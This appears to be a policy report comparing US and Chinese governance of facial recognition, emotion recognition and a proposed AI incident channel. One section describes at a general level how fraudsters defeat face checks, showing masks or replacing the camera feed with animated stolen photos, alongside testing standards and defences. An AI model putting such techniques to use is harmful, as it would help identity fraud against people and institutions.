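The errors also affect different people. A phone can wrongly unlock only for someone who tries to open it, but a police search can wrongly pick out someone who has never used the system and doesn't know it exists.

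### What American tests show

Developers from both countries submit software to NIST, which had results for more than 350 verification algorithms by March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. At a threshold of one false match per million, the algorithm ranked 112th on one set of border photos missed only about 1.1% of true matches. Ordinary products are therefore good at checking travellers who face the camera. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* warns that accuracy is much lower, and harder to measure, on surveillance images of people who are not cooperating.

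False match rates also vary greatly between demographic groups. NIST measures this with a database of about 350,000 people photographed at border crossings, sorted by sex and region of birth. In one example from NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, searches for East Asian women raised false alarms about 200 times as often as searches for East European women. Part of the reason is that the database includes 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, so searches for East Asian women have over three times as many faces from the same group to match by mistake. If most false matches occur within the same group, the rate per comparison is closer to 60 times as high.

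For West African women, the same correction widens the gap. Their false alarms were about 19 times as common, even though the database holds fewer than half as many of them, which implies a rate per comparison roughly 50 times as high. These estimates are rough, but they show why a single headline ratio can mislead. Another algorithm kept every group within three times the East European rate, so developers can avoid the largest gaps.

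Poor lighting explains many missed matches, but false matches occur even with excellent photos, partly because developers train software on too few faces from some groups. In 2019 NIST found that several algorithms developed in China made few false matches among East Asian faces, unlike most other algorithms. Developers in each country could therefore learn from testing on the other's population. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the disparities persisted in September 2026.

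Chinese companies remain among the leaders in facial recognition, though they no longer dominate. In August 2020 they filled seven of the top ten places in NIST's verification test (Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*). In February 2026 Cloudwalk and Megvii were in the top ten of a main identification category, alongside companies such as Japan's NEC and France's Idemia (Biometric Update's *STCon edges in among established facial recognition accuracy leaders in NIST 1:N*). The two tests differ, so the numbers don't measure a decline precisely. The US restricts exports to Cloudwalk and Megvii, but NIST, a US government laboratory, still tests their software.

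### China's rules for companies

Chinese citizens had complained about face scans for years before the government issued detailed rules. In 2019 Guo Bing, a law professor, sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou that had replaced fingerprint entry with facial recognition. The courts ordered the park to delete his face data and pay him 1,038 yuan, about 160 dollars.

The Cyberspace Administration of China and the police ministry jointly issued the *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), which took effect on 1 June 2025. The measures apply, for example, to a property company that wants residents to open the gate of an apartment compound with their faces.

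The company must first assess whether it needs the scans and what would happen if someone stole the data, and keep that assessment for at least three years. It must tell residents who will hold their data, for what purpose and for how long. If the company relies on consent, it must ask for that consent separately from any other agreement. Residents can later withdraw their consent. For a child under 14, a parent or guardian has to consent.

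A resident who refuses a face scan must have another reasonable and convenient way in, such as a card. The company may not trick or pressure anyone into using the scanner. It must keep the face data in the device at the gate, unless a law provides otherwise or the resident separately agrees to let it leave. Apple similarly keeps the face data that unlocks an iPhone on the phone itself, so engineers in both countries already accept local storage as a defence against theft.

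Once a company in China stores the faces of 100,000 people, it has 30 working days to file with the provincial cyberspace office. The filing must include details of its storage systems and technology suppliers, according to Huld's *Using Facial Recognition in China*. Officials then check the documents within 15 working days. The filings can help regulators find weak security before thieves do, and they also show the state where the largest private collections of faces are.

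The measures allow facial recognition equipment in public places only if it is needed for public security and the installer puts up clear signs. They ban it in hotel rooms, public baths, changing rooms and toilets.

The measures set no fines of their own, so enforcement depends on other laws. In September 2026 the CAC publicised a case in which local officials fined a property company in Chongqing that had installed more than ten cameras and stored over 5,000 customers' face records for marketing without separate consent. HexCode had not previously seen a public case that directly applied the privacy law's rule on cameras in public places (*Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases*, 2026). The company held far fewer than 100,000 faces, which shows that the consent rules also apply to smaller collections, though a single case is little evidence of how often officials enforce them.

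The measures exclude facial recognition used for research or for training algorithms, so a company that trains software on faces is exempt from their specific rules on local storage, filing and alternatives to facial recognition. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the translation, calls this a loophole that apparently allows unrestricted use. That may go too far, because China's general privacy law still protects face data.

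### Room for the police

The measures' exceptions leave the police wide discretion, even though the measures do not exempt the police by name and their definition of a data processor covers any organisation. Other laws can override the duties to notify people, keep data on the device and offer an alternative to facial recognition. The measures permit cameras that are "necessary to maintain public security" without defining the phrase or naming an independent body to judge the need. They do not require police to get a warrant for a search or publish how often they search, and they do not limit who may go on a watchlist.

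The measures also encourage companies to verify people through the national population database and the state's online identity service, so companies store fewer faces but depend more on the state.

Rules in force since 1 October 2026 expanded police powers to inspect companies that handle personal information, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Expands Public Security Inspection Powers Across Corporate Networks* (2026). The inspections cover data classification, algorithm safety and the logs of international users. Chinese law therefore gives residents some protection from landlords and shops, but much less from the police.

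### American law

Congress has passed no general law on facial recognition or biometric privacy. The strongest American protections are state laws, the best known of which is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It requires a company to give written notice and get a written release before collecting a scan of someone's face. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one case under the Act. In 2024 the Illinois legislature limited each person to one recovery from a company for repeated scans by the same method, which greatly reduced what companies might owe.

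Texas leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who won a $1.4 billion settlement from Meta in 2024. Most other states have no comparable biometric law. China has national rules, but residents depend largely on officials to enforce them, while someone in Illinois can sue a company and expect substantial damages.

The FTC fills some of the gaps by treating careless or misleading uses of facial recognition as unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using the technology for security in its stores. The chain's software had produced thousands of false matches, and staff had followed, searched or expelled innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. In 2024 the FTC accused the developer IntelliVision of claiming without adequate evidence that its software was free of racial and gender bias.

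Neither the FTC nor the Illinois Act stops the police from using facial recognition. Because the Act does not apply to state and local agencies, American law in some places also regulates shops' use of the technology more strictly than police use. Some states and cities restrict police use, so a person's protection depends on where they live.

### Disputes over police and immigration agents

About 10% of American police departments use facial recognition, according to the Federation of American Scientists. New York's police made 2,878 arrests with it in their first five years of using it, and investigators elsewhere have used it to find trafficked children. Police and child-protection groups would therefore oppose a general ban.

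The Federation also counted at least nine wrongful arrests linked to false matches by March 2026, mostly of Black people. The count is a minimum because police don't always tell defendants that they used the software. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded man. Police contributed to the error by arresting him without corroborating evidence. In a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested, Detroit barred officers from arresting anyone on a facial recognition result alone.

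US immigration agents have taken facial recognition from the police station to the street. With a phone app called Mobile Fortify, they can scan someone's face and search several government databases. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) criticises the app's use during a large operation in Minnesota. Minneapolis estimates that agents made 4,000 arrests during the operation, but that total does not show how many began with a scan.

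The app gives people less choice than China's measures give residents at an apartment gate. According to a Homeland Security document, people cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photos for 15 years, even those of citizens. The department defends the app as lawful and says it uses a high matching threshold, but that doesn't answer the objection that agents scan people without consent.

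Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also plans to give local police a face-scanning app that checks immigration status. More than a thousand agencies could receive it, according to *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026). Court documents in Maine show how ICE's data on a person can also reach the systems that screen travellers at the border, according to *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026).

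### Protecting faces from theft

The two countries' policy documents agreed only weakly on privacy, but governments don't need a common idea of privacy to oppose the theft of facial data. Nobody can replace stolen facial data the way a bank can replace a stolen password.

In August 2026 Chinese police publicised ten cases in which criminals had harvested and traded personal data. People's Daily Online's *China strengthens privacy protection as infringement cases revealed* (2026) reports that the gangs broke into computer systems, gave people small bribes or worked with insiders. Police databases can also leak. In 2019 the Dutch researcher Victor Gevers found that the Chinese surveillance company SenseNets had left records on more than 2.5 million people, including their recent locations, open to anyone online. The same year, hackers stole about 184,000 images of travellers' faces from a contractor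 to US border officials.

Cooperation against data theft is easiest when the thief is a criminal and much harder when one government suspects the other. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen the fingerprints of 5.6 million people from its personnel office. American officials blamed China, and Chinese state media called it a criminal case. Neither side is likely to stop spying on the other's officials, so a realistic agreement would cover criminal markets for stolen data and exclude espionage.

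### How a fake gets past a face check

Criminals can attack a face check in two ways. In a presentation attack, they show the camera a fake, such as a printed photo, a video on a phone or a silicone mask. In an injection attack, they bypass the camera and feed a recording or live deepfake straight into the app, often through a virtual camera. The software may then receive a realistic moving face without the paper edges or screen glare that can reveal a presentation attack.

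Criminals used the second method against China's tax system. Shanghai prosecutors described a pair who bought stolen photos and personal details, animated the faces so that they blinked and nodded, and used a modified phone to send the videos in place of the live camera feed. They registered shell companies and issued fake tax invoices worth about 500 million yuan. The US Treasury's financial-crime bureau warned banks in 2024 about fraudsters who use deepfakes to defeat identity checks. China's draft ban on using virtual humans to defeat such checks addresses the same threat.

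The main international test for presentation attacks is ISO/IEC 30107-3. A laboratory makes several kinds of fake, tries each one repeatedly and calculates

error rate for one kind of fake = attacks accepted as genuine / attacks attempted

Laboratories report results for each kind of fake separately because an average can hide a weakness. If a system stops all 100 printed photos but accepts 30 of 100 masks, its average error is 15%, but criminals can choose to use masks, which fool it 30% of the time. The laboratory also counts how many genuine users the system rejects, since a system could stop every attack by rejecting everyone. Even if 150 attacks of one kind all fail, the true success rate for that kind could still be about 2%, and the test does not measure how the system handles types of fake the laboratory did not try.

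Because the tester uses the real camera, a product can pass this test and still fail against injection, in which an attacker replaces the video feed with a fake. The European standards body CEN published a specification for injection tests in 2024, and ISO has been developing an international one. Testers have to examine whether an attacker can replace the feed and whether the software can recognise the fake. To guard against injection, an app might check that the video comes from a physical camera, or flash random colours on the screen and look for their reflection on the face.

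NIST's 2025 identity guidelines also call for controls against injected and forged media. Route Fifty's *NIST releases final digital identity guidelines after years of drafts* (2025) reports that the final version drops the references to equity in earlier drafts. American officials might therefore find it easier to discuss forged media than unequal error rates.

Laboratories in the two countries could test the same phones, compare results and exchange samples of new attacks. Exchanging samples would carry some risk, because a working sample shows how to carry out the attack. The laboratories could start with attacks that criminals already use widely, and give developers time to fix any new weakness before describing it.

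### The case against joint standards

Human-rights advocates can object that such cooperation would not limit the worst uses. In Xinjiang, where the authorities have detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, police have combined face scans at checkpoints with other personal records. The practice spread beyond the region. In 2019 The New York Times reported that authorities in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, had screened faces 500,000 times in a month to see whether they belonged to Uyghurs.

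That October, the US Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List for their part in repression in Xinjiang. The listing restricts their access to American technology. They were 20 police bodies and eight companies, including Hikvision, Dahua, SenseTime and Megvii. The department added CloudWalk and SenseNets in 2020. Biometric Update's *Chinese government and biometrics suppliers respond to U.S. Entity List expansion* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry accused Washington of interfering in China's affairs and demanded that it withdraw the restrictions. Beijing presents its security measures in Xinjiang as a lawful response to terrorism.

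A joint standard could make such companies look respectable even if it covered only technical quality. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) made this argument about the FBI's list of certified biometric products when it asked the FBI to review the Chinese companies on it. The committee's leaders said the companies could use certification as a "seal of approval" when selling to the US government and other customers in America and abroad, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmakers demand FBI reconsider certifying biometric scanners from China*. This is a claim about what sellers could do, and evidence that certification had persuaded a buyer would be stronger. NIST's rankings raise a similar concern. NIST does not regulate facial recognition, but its results often shape what agencies buy, as Biometric Update's *NIST nominee pressed on AI standards, facial recognition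 oversight* explains.

The objection applies to Washington as well, because American officials who ask Beijing to restrict police cameras would have to explain Mobile Fortify. The two systems are still far from equivalent. Americans can challenge the police in court and in the press, as Williams did, but Chinese citizens have much less room to do so. Even so, the expansion of street scanning makes either government less likely to propose strict limits on the other's police.

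### Separating tests from uses

Defenders of cooperation can reply that setting a standard for testing a product does not require approving any use of it. Under ISO/IEC 30107-3, for example, a laboratory can measure whether a system accepts a mask without deciding whether a bank, a landlord or the police should own the system. Both countries' national standards bodies belong to ISO's biometrics subcommittee, so they already have a place to work on such standards.

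Chinese proposals at the ITU show how technical standards can fail to stay separate from policing policy. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. The uses suggested in one draft included police examining people in public places and comparing faces with a blacklist. An engineer might see these as examples of what a system must be able to do, but a government that adopted the standard could treat them as a model for policing.

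ITU standards are voluntary, but the newspaper found that countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt them as policy. Human-rights groups rarely help draft them. The proposals show that a technical committee can end up describing how police should use a product, even when it has no mandate to decide whether they should use it. They came from companies, so they don't prove that Beijing had a single plan, and a list of suggested uses does not show that any country built a surveillance system because of it.

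The two governments could reduce this risk by limiting joint work to one-to-one identity checks and the protection of stored data. They could leave watchlists, crowd monitoring and ethnicity recognition out of the documents, and exclude companies sanctioned for abuses from joint projects. Privacy groups could review the drafts, although China would probably accept independent Chinese critics less readily than academics or industry experts.

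Improving the accuracy of facial recognition is harder to separate from how it is used than improving its resistance to fake faces. A better search algorithm prevents some false matches of innocent people, but it also helps police track a dissident through a crowd. NIST can publish error rates for both countries' products without sharing its methods for improving them, so the two governments can compare results without jointly developing search software.

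## Do both countries see a risk in affect recognition?

Both countries see a risk in chatbots that exploit people's emotions, especially children's. They have done much less about software that is supposed to read emotions for police, schools or employers. Such software is also harder to check than facial recognition, because nobody has a reliable test of whether a frowning student is bored, worried or concentrating.

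### What a face reveals

Many affect recognition products rely on basic emotion theory, which Ekman developed from cross-cultural research. It holds that a few emotions have the same facial signs everywhere. According to the review *From seeing to showing*, the theory's long dominance may have led researchers to study how people read expressions more than how they produce them. Two viewers can agree that a face looks angry even if the person isn't angry.

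In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other scientists reviewed research on facial expressions during emotional episodes. One analysis they relied on combined 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, people made the expected expression only 19% of the time. The average correlation between the strength of an expression and measures of the emotion was 0.32, so the expression accounted for about a tenth of the variation in the emotion (0.32 squared is about 0.10).

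Barrett and her colleagues also found that most studies don't report how often an expression appears without the emotion. In two studies of winning judo fighters, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 gave the smile that supposedly shows real happiness. Facing an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* quotes the reviewers' conclusion: "It is not possible to confidently infer happiness from a smile". Even professional actors portrayed only three of 13 emotions with moderate consistency, according to *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*.

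Other researchers find more information in the face. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, people in North America, Europe and Japan watched 2,185 emotional videos. The researchers could predict the average feeling very accurately from the average facial reaction to each video, and most facial movements had a common meaning across the cultures. But individuals varied a great deal, and the study did not cover China. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* argues that facial patterns carry signs of specific emotions, beyond how pleasant or activated a person feels. Some of these signs may be too subtle for the naked eye.

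These findings are compatible with the 2019 review. Averaging many viewers' reactions cancels out personal quirks, so a film studio could use their faces to learn which scene frightened them, but a police officer reading one person's face has no other reactions to average it with.

### How well AI models do

General AI models can combine a face with a voice, a posture and a setting. Jia, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Face Is Not All You Need*, tested seven models on 2,000 video clips with seven possible emotions, so random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. With the face, body, scene and sound intact, the best model got 51% right. Disgust was especially hard, and no model recognised it in more than about 21% of the clips that showed it.

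Pictures may even have lowered some models' scores. GPT-5 mini scored 27% on complete clips and 50% on clips with only sound, though the two sets apparently contained different clips. Most of the models were small or fast versions, so flagship models may do better.

People don't agree perfectly on these questions either. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) reports another benchmark on which people scored about 73 out of 100 and the best models about 62, a fairly small gap. However, such tests mostly measure whether a model agrees with the people who labelled the clips, not whether it correctly identifies what the person on screen felt.

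### Searching a crowd for a few liars

Lie detection is easier to test than emotion recognition, because researchers can ask people to lie and then check the system's results. It also shows that even when a system is fairly accurate, most of the people it flags as liars can be telling the truth.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 travellers are lying to border officers, and a detector is right 80% of the time about liars and honest people alike. It flags 80 of the 100 liars. It also flags 20% of the 9,900 honest travellers, which is 1,980 people. Of the 2,060 people it flags, fewer than 4% are lying. In general,

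share of flagged people who are lying = ap / (ap + (1 − a)(1 − p))

where *a* is the detector's accuracy and *p* is the share of travellers who are lying.

| Accuracy | Liars flagged | Honest travellers flagged | Share of flagged people who are lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 58 | 4,158 | 1.4% |
| 71% | 71 | 2,871 | 2.4% |
| 80% | 80 | 1,980 | 3.9% |
| 99% | 99 | 99 | 50% |

An accuracy of 80% is a high estimate for unfamiliar situations. *SVC 2025* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 21 teams built detectors. The best was 62.4% accurate, compared with about 54% for humans by the paper's estimate. In the next contest, described in *SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the winner reached 71.35%. The runner-up reached 57.62%, and its other scores suggest that it gave nearly everyone the same answer.

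Lie detection is harder when a system is used on people from a country not in its training data. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepGPT*, built a system that was right 73% of the time on one collection of game-show clips. When they trained it on contestants from one country and tested it on contestants from another, using shows from the United States, Germany, Vietnam and Bulgaria, its average accuracy was about 58%. Two-thirds of the contestants in those shows were lying, so calling everyone a liar would have been right about 67% of the time if the test clips kept that proportion.

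A lie detector's flags are more likely to be correct when more of the people tested are lying, as may be the case in an interrogation room. If half of all suspects lie, 80% of those flagged by a detector with 80% accuracy will be lying. The detector will still flag one in five honest suspects, and officers may then press them harder.

### Who has used it

*Emotional Entanglement* (2021) is the fullest public account of the Chinese market for affect recognition. Its publisher, ARTICLE 19, is a human-rights group that wants the technology banned. The group's researchers searched Chinese academic databases, a company directory, news reports and marketing material, and examined 27 companies selling to police, schools and the car industry.

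Chinese police were trying affect recognition at railway stations and in interrogations. According to a local news story, a system made by Alpha Hawkeye helped the authorities at Yiwu railway station catch 153 "criminals" in a year, but the story's headline was about people carrying two identity cards. Another company, Miaodong, said the accuracy of its interrogation software had risen from 50% to 80% after police shared archived videos. Some companies hinted to police that their products could help officers get around suspects' protection against self-incrimination.

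A system from Hanwang Education scored each pupil's behaviour in school. It rated one student as focused for 94% of his English lessons but low in participation, because he had answered only one question in a week. A Great Wall car played livelier music when it classified a reporter as angry. Taipei Times (2021) reported that another company, Taigusys, had also installed its systems in prisons and care homes.

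ARTICLE 19 has good evidence of what companies sold and which police forces ran trials, but weaker evidence of how widely the products were used. Some of the companies may have closed, and the best-documented cases are more than five years old. But there is still interest in using the technology for policing. Huang and colleagues, who work at Chinese universities, present their 2026 lie detector as a tool for forensics and security.

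American practice helped to inspire the Chinese market. In 2007 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began training airport officers to spot suspicious behaviour and facial expressions. ARTICLE 19 found that Chinese police researchers and companies cited the programme as a success without mentioning that American auditors and civil-liberties groups had attacked its scientific basis. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, advised limiting the programme's funding after the TSA had spent about 900 million dollars on it. The programme used human observers, but it shared affect recognition software's assumption that hidden intentions can be read from a face.

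American companies have also used affect recognition software. HireVue, which runs video job interviews, stopped analysing applicants' faces after complaints but continued to analyse what they said. The insurer MetLife used a program, Cogito, that monitored calls and prompted staff to sound more energetic or empathetic. Microsoft withdrew emotion recognition from its public face-analysis service in 2022, partly because scientists disagreed about what emotions are. These withdrawals mostly concern faces, and companies can still buy software that analyses voices or text.

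### China's rules of 2026

China's measures on human-like interactive AI, in force since 15 July 2026, mainly cover companion chatbots, meaning services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they exclude customer service, work assistants and education. They therefore do not cover a classroom camera that scores pupils' attention.

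Providers may not offer virtual partners or family members to anyone under 18, and need a guardian's consent to offer other companions to children under 14. When a user shows extreme emotions, the service must produce calming content and encourage the person to seek help. If a life is in danger, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers must also remind users who seem dependent that they are talking to AI, and notify them about their usage after every two hours without a break.

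Providers also may not emotionally manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. This rule addresses a danger of affect recognition, since a provider could use a program that detects loneliness to sell users something when they are lonely.

Separate Chinese rules require ethics reviews of AI work. Latham & Watkins date them to 20 March 2026, while 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, say that ten departments published them on 2 April with immediate effect. Organisations whose AI work could raise ethical risks must set up a committee to review it. Outside experts must also review some high-risk projects that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. An AI companion designed to change someone's mood could need this outside review. It is less clear whether software that only labels a suspect as tense would need it, because the software doesn't try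 to change the suspect's emotions.

### A duty to notice distress

A company can't respond to a user's distress without noticing it, so rules meant to protect people from emotional harm may encourage companies to monitor their emotions. The draft of the Chinese measures explicitly directed providers to assess users' emotions and dependence while protecting their privacy, according to *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026). Latham & Watkins' account of the final version emphasizes responding more than assessing, but Xinhua (2026) still describes the rules as requiring platforms to detect emotional distress.

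How much a company has to infer depends on the evidence it uses. If a user types that they want to die, a companion app only has to recognise the statement. It can also measure directly how long someone has been chatting. Judging a user's emotions from a trembling voice or from their face on a phone camera is much less certain and requires more sensitive data. Regulators could limit companies to using people's words and hours of use unless a user agrees to more.

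That limit would miss people who hide their distress. Supporters of closer monitoring can also reasonably argue that false alarms do little harm if the service only displays a helpline number, but this argument is weaker if the service calls a parent who may be part of the problem. The draft would also have required a human to take over the conversation when a user clearly raised self-harm. Singer and Sheehan report the legal scholar Jeremy Daum's warning that a stranger's sudden arrival could make matters worse.

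Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and a member of TC260, proposed that the rules should cover a conversation if it meets two of three conditions: emotion recognition is switched on, its results change the model's answers, and the model speaks in a structured empathetic style. But a model with emotion recognition switched off would fail the first two conditions, so an affectionate companion that didn't monitor its users' emotions could fall outside the rules. This would protect users' privacy but leave them without the safeguards against dependence.

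By contrast, the Chinese scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, want the rules to base special protection on users' mental state as well as their age. Depressed adults could benefit, but companies would first have to find out which users are depressed.

### American and European law

California and New York have passed laws on companion chatbots that resemble the Chinese measures. Both states require companies to tell users they are not talking to a human, and to refer them to help if they express suicidal thoughts. California also requires a reminder to take a break every three hours, compared with every two hours in China, but only for users the company knows are minors. New York requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts that a user *expresses* to the companion. That wording is a useful model because it does not require companies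 to search for feelings the user has kept private.

The two countries enforce their rules differently. Californians can sue for damages, while Chinese companies answer mainly to the CAC and must submit safety assessments before launch. The deeper difference, Xin Yanyan (2026) argues in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, is that American law treats users as rational people who may choose their own relationships with AI and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while Chinese law treats them as vulnerable and tries to protect their ties to other people. This contrast is slightly overstated, since California's break reminders also assume that young users need help to stop.

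When Singer and Sheehan compared the two countries in February 2026, US federal action had gone no further than an inquiry and a bill. The FTC had begun examining how several chatbots affect children in September 2025, and Senator Josh Hawley had introduced a bipartisan bill to protect children from chatbots. Neither was aimed at emotion recognition in workplaces or policing. State biometric laws may apply when software scans a face, but they mainly regulate collecting the data, not drawing conclusions from it. Illinois also requires employers to get applicants' consent before using AI to analyse their video interviews.

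The European Union has taken a third approach. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban stops a call centre from using voice to track the emotions of its employees, but not those of its customers. The ban also does not cover most police use or software that analyses only text.

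| Use | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots | National rules on dependence, crises and minors | State laws on disclosure and self-harm | Must disclose that they are AI |
| Workplaces | No specific national ban | No federal ban; some state consent rules | Banned, with medical and safety exceptions |
| Schools | No specific national ban | No federal ban | Banned, with the same exceptions |
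| Police | No specific national ban | No federal ban | Mostly allowed, with conditions |

### Where the two could work together

The two countries' aims overlap strongly on protecting minors and preventing emotional dependence. Officials in both could compare findings on whether break reminders reduce use, how often distress detectors raise false alarms, and what happens after a company contacts a parent. Singer and Sheehan describe the two systems as parallel experiments from which each side could learn. Americans could exchange such results without endorsing all of the Chinese measures, which also ban AI companions from producing content that incites subversion or promotes "historical nihilism".

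The overlap between the two countries is weak on police and classroom use. Neither government has offered to restrict its own police, and no known official US-China statement names affect recognition.

Joint testing would be a more modest step. Laboratories could try the same products on American and Chinese volunteers and report the results for each group separately. They could also require sellers to state whether a product claims to recognise a visible expression, a felt emotion or a lie, and then test that claim. For lie detectors, they could publish how many honest people they flag when liars are rare, as at a border, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show this.

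Even with a testing standard, it would be hard to check whether software had correctly identified what a person feels. Scientists have no objective measure that reliably separates anger from fear, so they usually compare the software's output with what people say they feel or what observers think those people feel. A standard could require testers to disclose which comparison they used.

The two countries could build on an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 30150-1, published in 2022 after a Chinese proposal. It sets out a general model for user interfaces that recognise and respond to emotion. It describes the parts of such a system but does not specify how accurate the system must be before someone relies on it. Both countries' standards bodies belong to the joint ISO and IEC committee responsible for the standard and could propose a companion standard for testing the validity of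 these systems.

ARTICLE 19 fears that international standards could spread the assumptions behind emotion recognition, and a test might make a poor product look scientifically approved. To reduce that risk, a standard could let laboratories conclude that a product does not measure what its seller claims. But even good test results would not answer the group's main objection. Unreliable software leads police to suspect innocent people, and software that could read emotions would also do harm, by letting police look into thoughts that a suspect has a right to keep private.

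## What would a common way of reporting AI incidents involve?

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel for warning each other when something goes wrong with AI. Whether it could be used to report cross-border deepfake fraud or thefts of face data depends on what the two governments mean by an incident, and they have said very little about that.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

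American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as "setting up the table". The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to US restrictions on AI chips. Both sides spoke well of the discussion afterwards but issued no joint statement and started no joint project.

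MacCarthy and Schonander, like Singer, blame the mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese foreign policy officials, which let the talks drift into politics and trade. The mismatch was only partial. According to Geopolitechs, a foreign ministry department led the Chinese side, but the science and industry ministries and the CAC, which regulates deepfakes in China, also took part.

No second round of talks followed, though President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Trump returned to office, the two governments talked mostly about chip exports.

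Fear of AI-assisted hacking brought the United States and China back to the subject. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software, and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point. It also helps to explain why the official talks since then have included so little about deepfakes.

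Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, and China's foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May. Trump was doubtful about restrictions, telling Fox News that it was hard to propose guardrails "when we are competing with each other".

The US proposed the incident channel on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and suggested a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Bessent did not explain how the system would work. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip controls out of it.

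The New York meeting was mainly about trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in only one sentence, at the end. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Economic officials meet often, which probably helped them agree quickly. But someone has to be available to read incident warnings at any hour, and trade negotiators do not seem well suited to that job.

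Within a week the presidents had met in Washington and adopted the idea. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' almost identical statements. Both governments promised a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in November and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American statement uses the Trump administration's name for AI, "super intelligence". The leaders also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

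Officials on both sides then described the dialogue's limits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun welcomed further talks but said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

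Trump and Xi repeated this disagreement in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules and warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

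### What is settled about the channel

It is unclear whether the dialogue held its promised November session, and no public account confirms that a working session took place. Two days before the presidents met, the governments had not announced a separate date for the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so officials may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

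| Question | Public answer by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Is the channel working? | Both governments have agreed to set it up; neither has announced that it is open |
| What triggers a warning? | "Serious incidents", according to Bessent; no published definition |
| Who sends and receives warnings? | Not announced |
| How fast? | "Promptly", with no deadline |
| What happens next? | Not announced |

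Bessent came closest to defining the channel's scope in a speech on 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that either country could use it to alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. The Chinese summary of the agreement contains neither detail.

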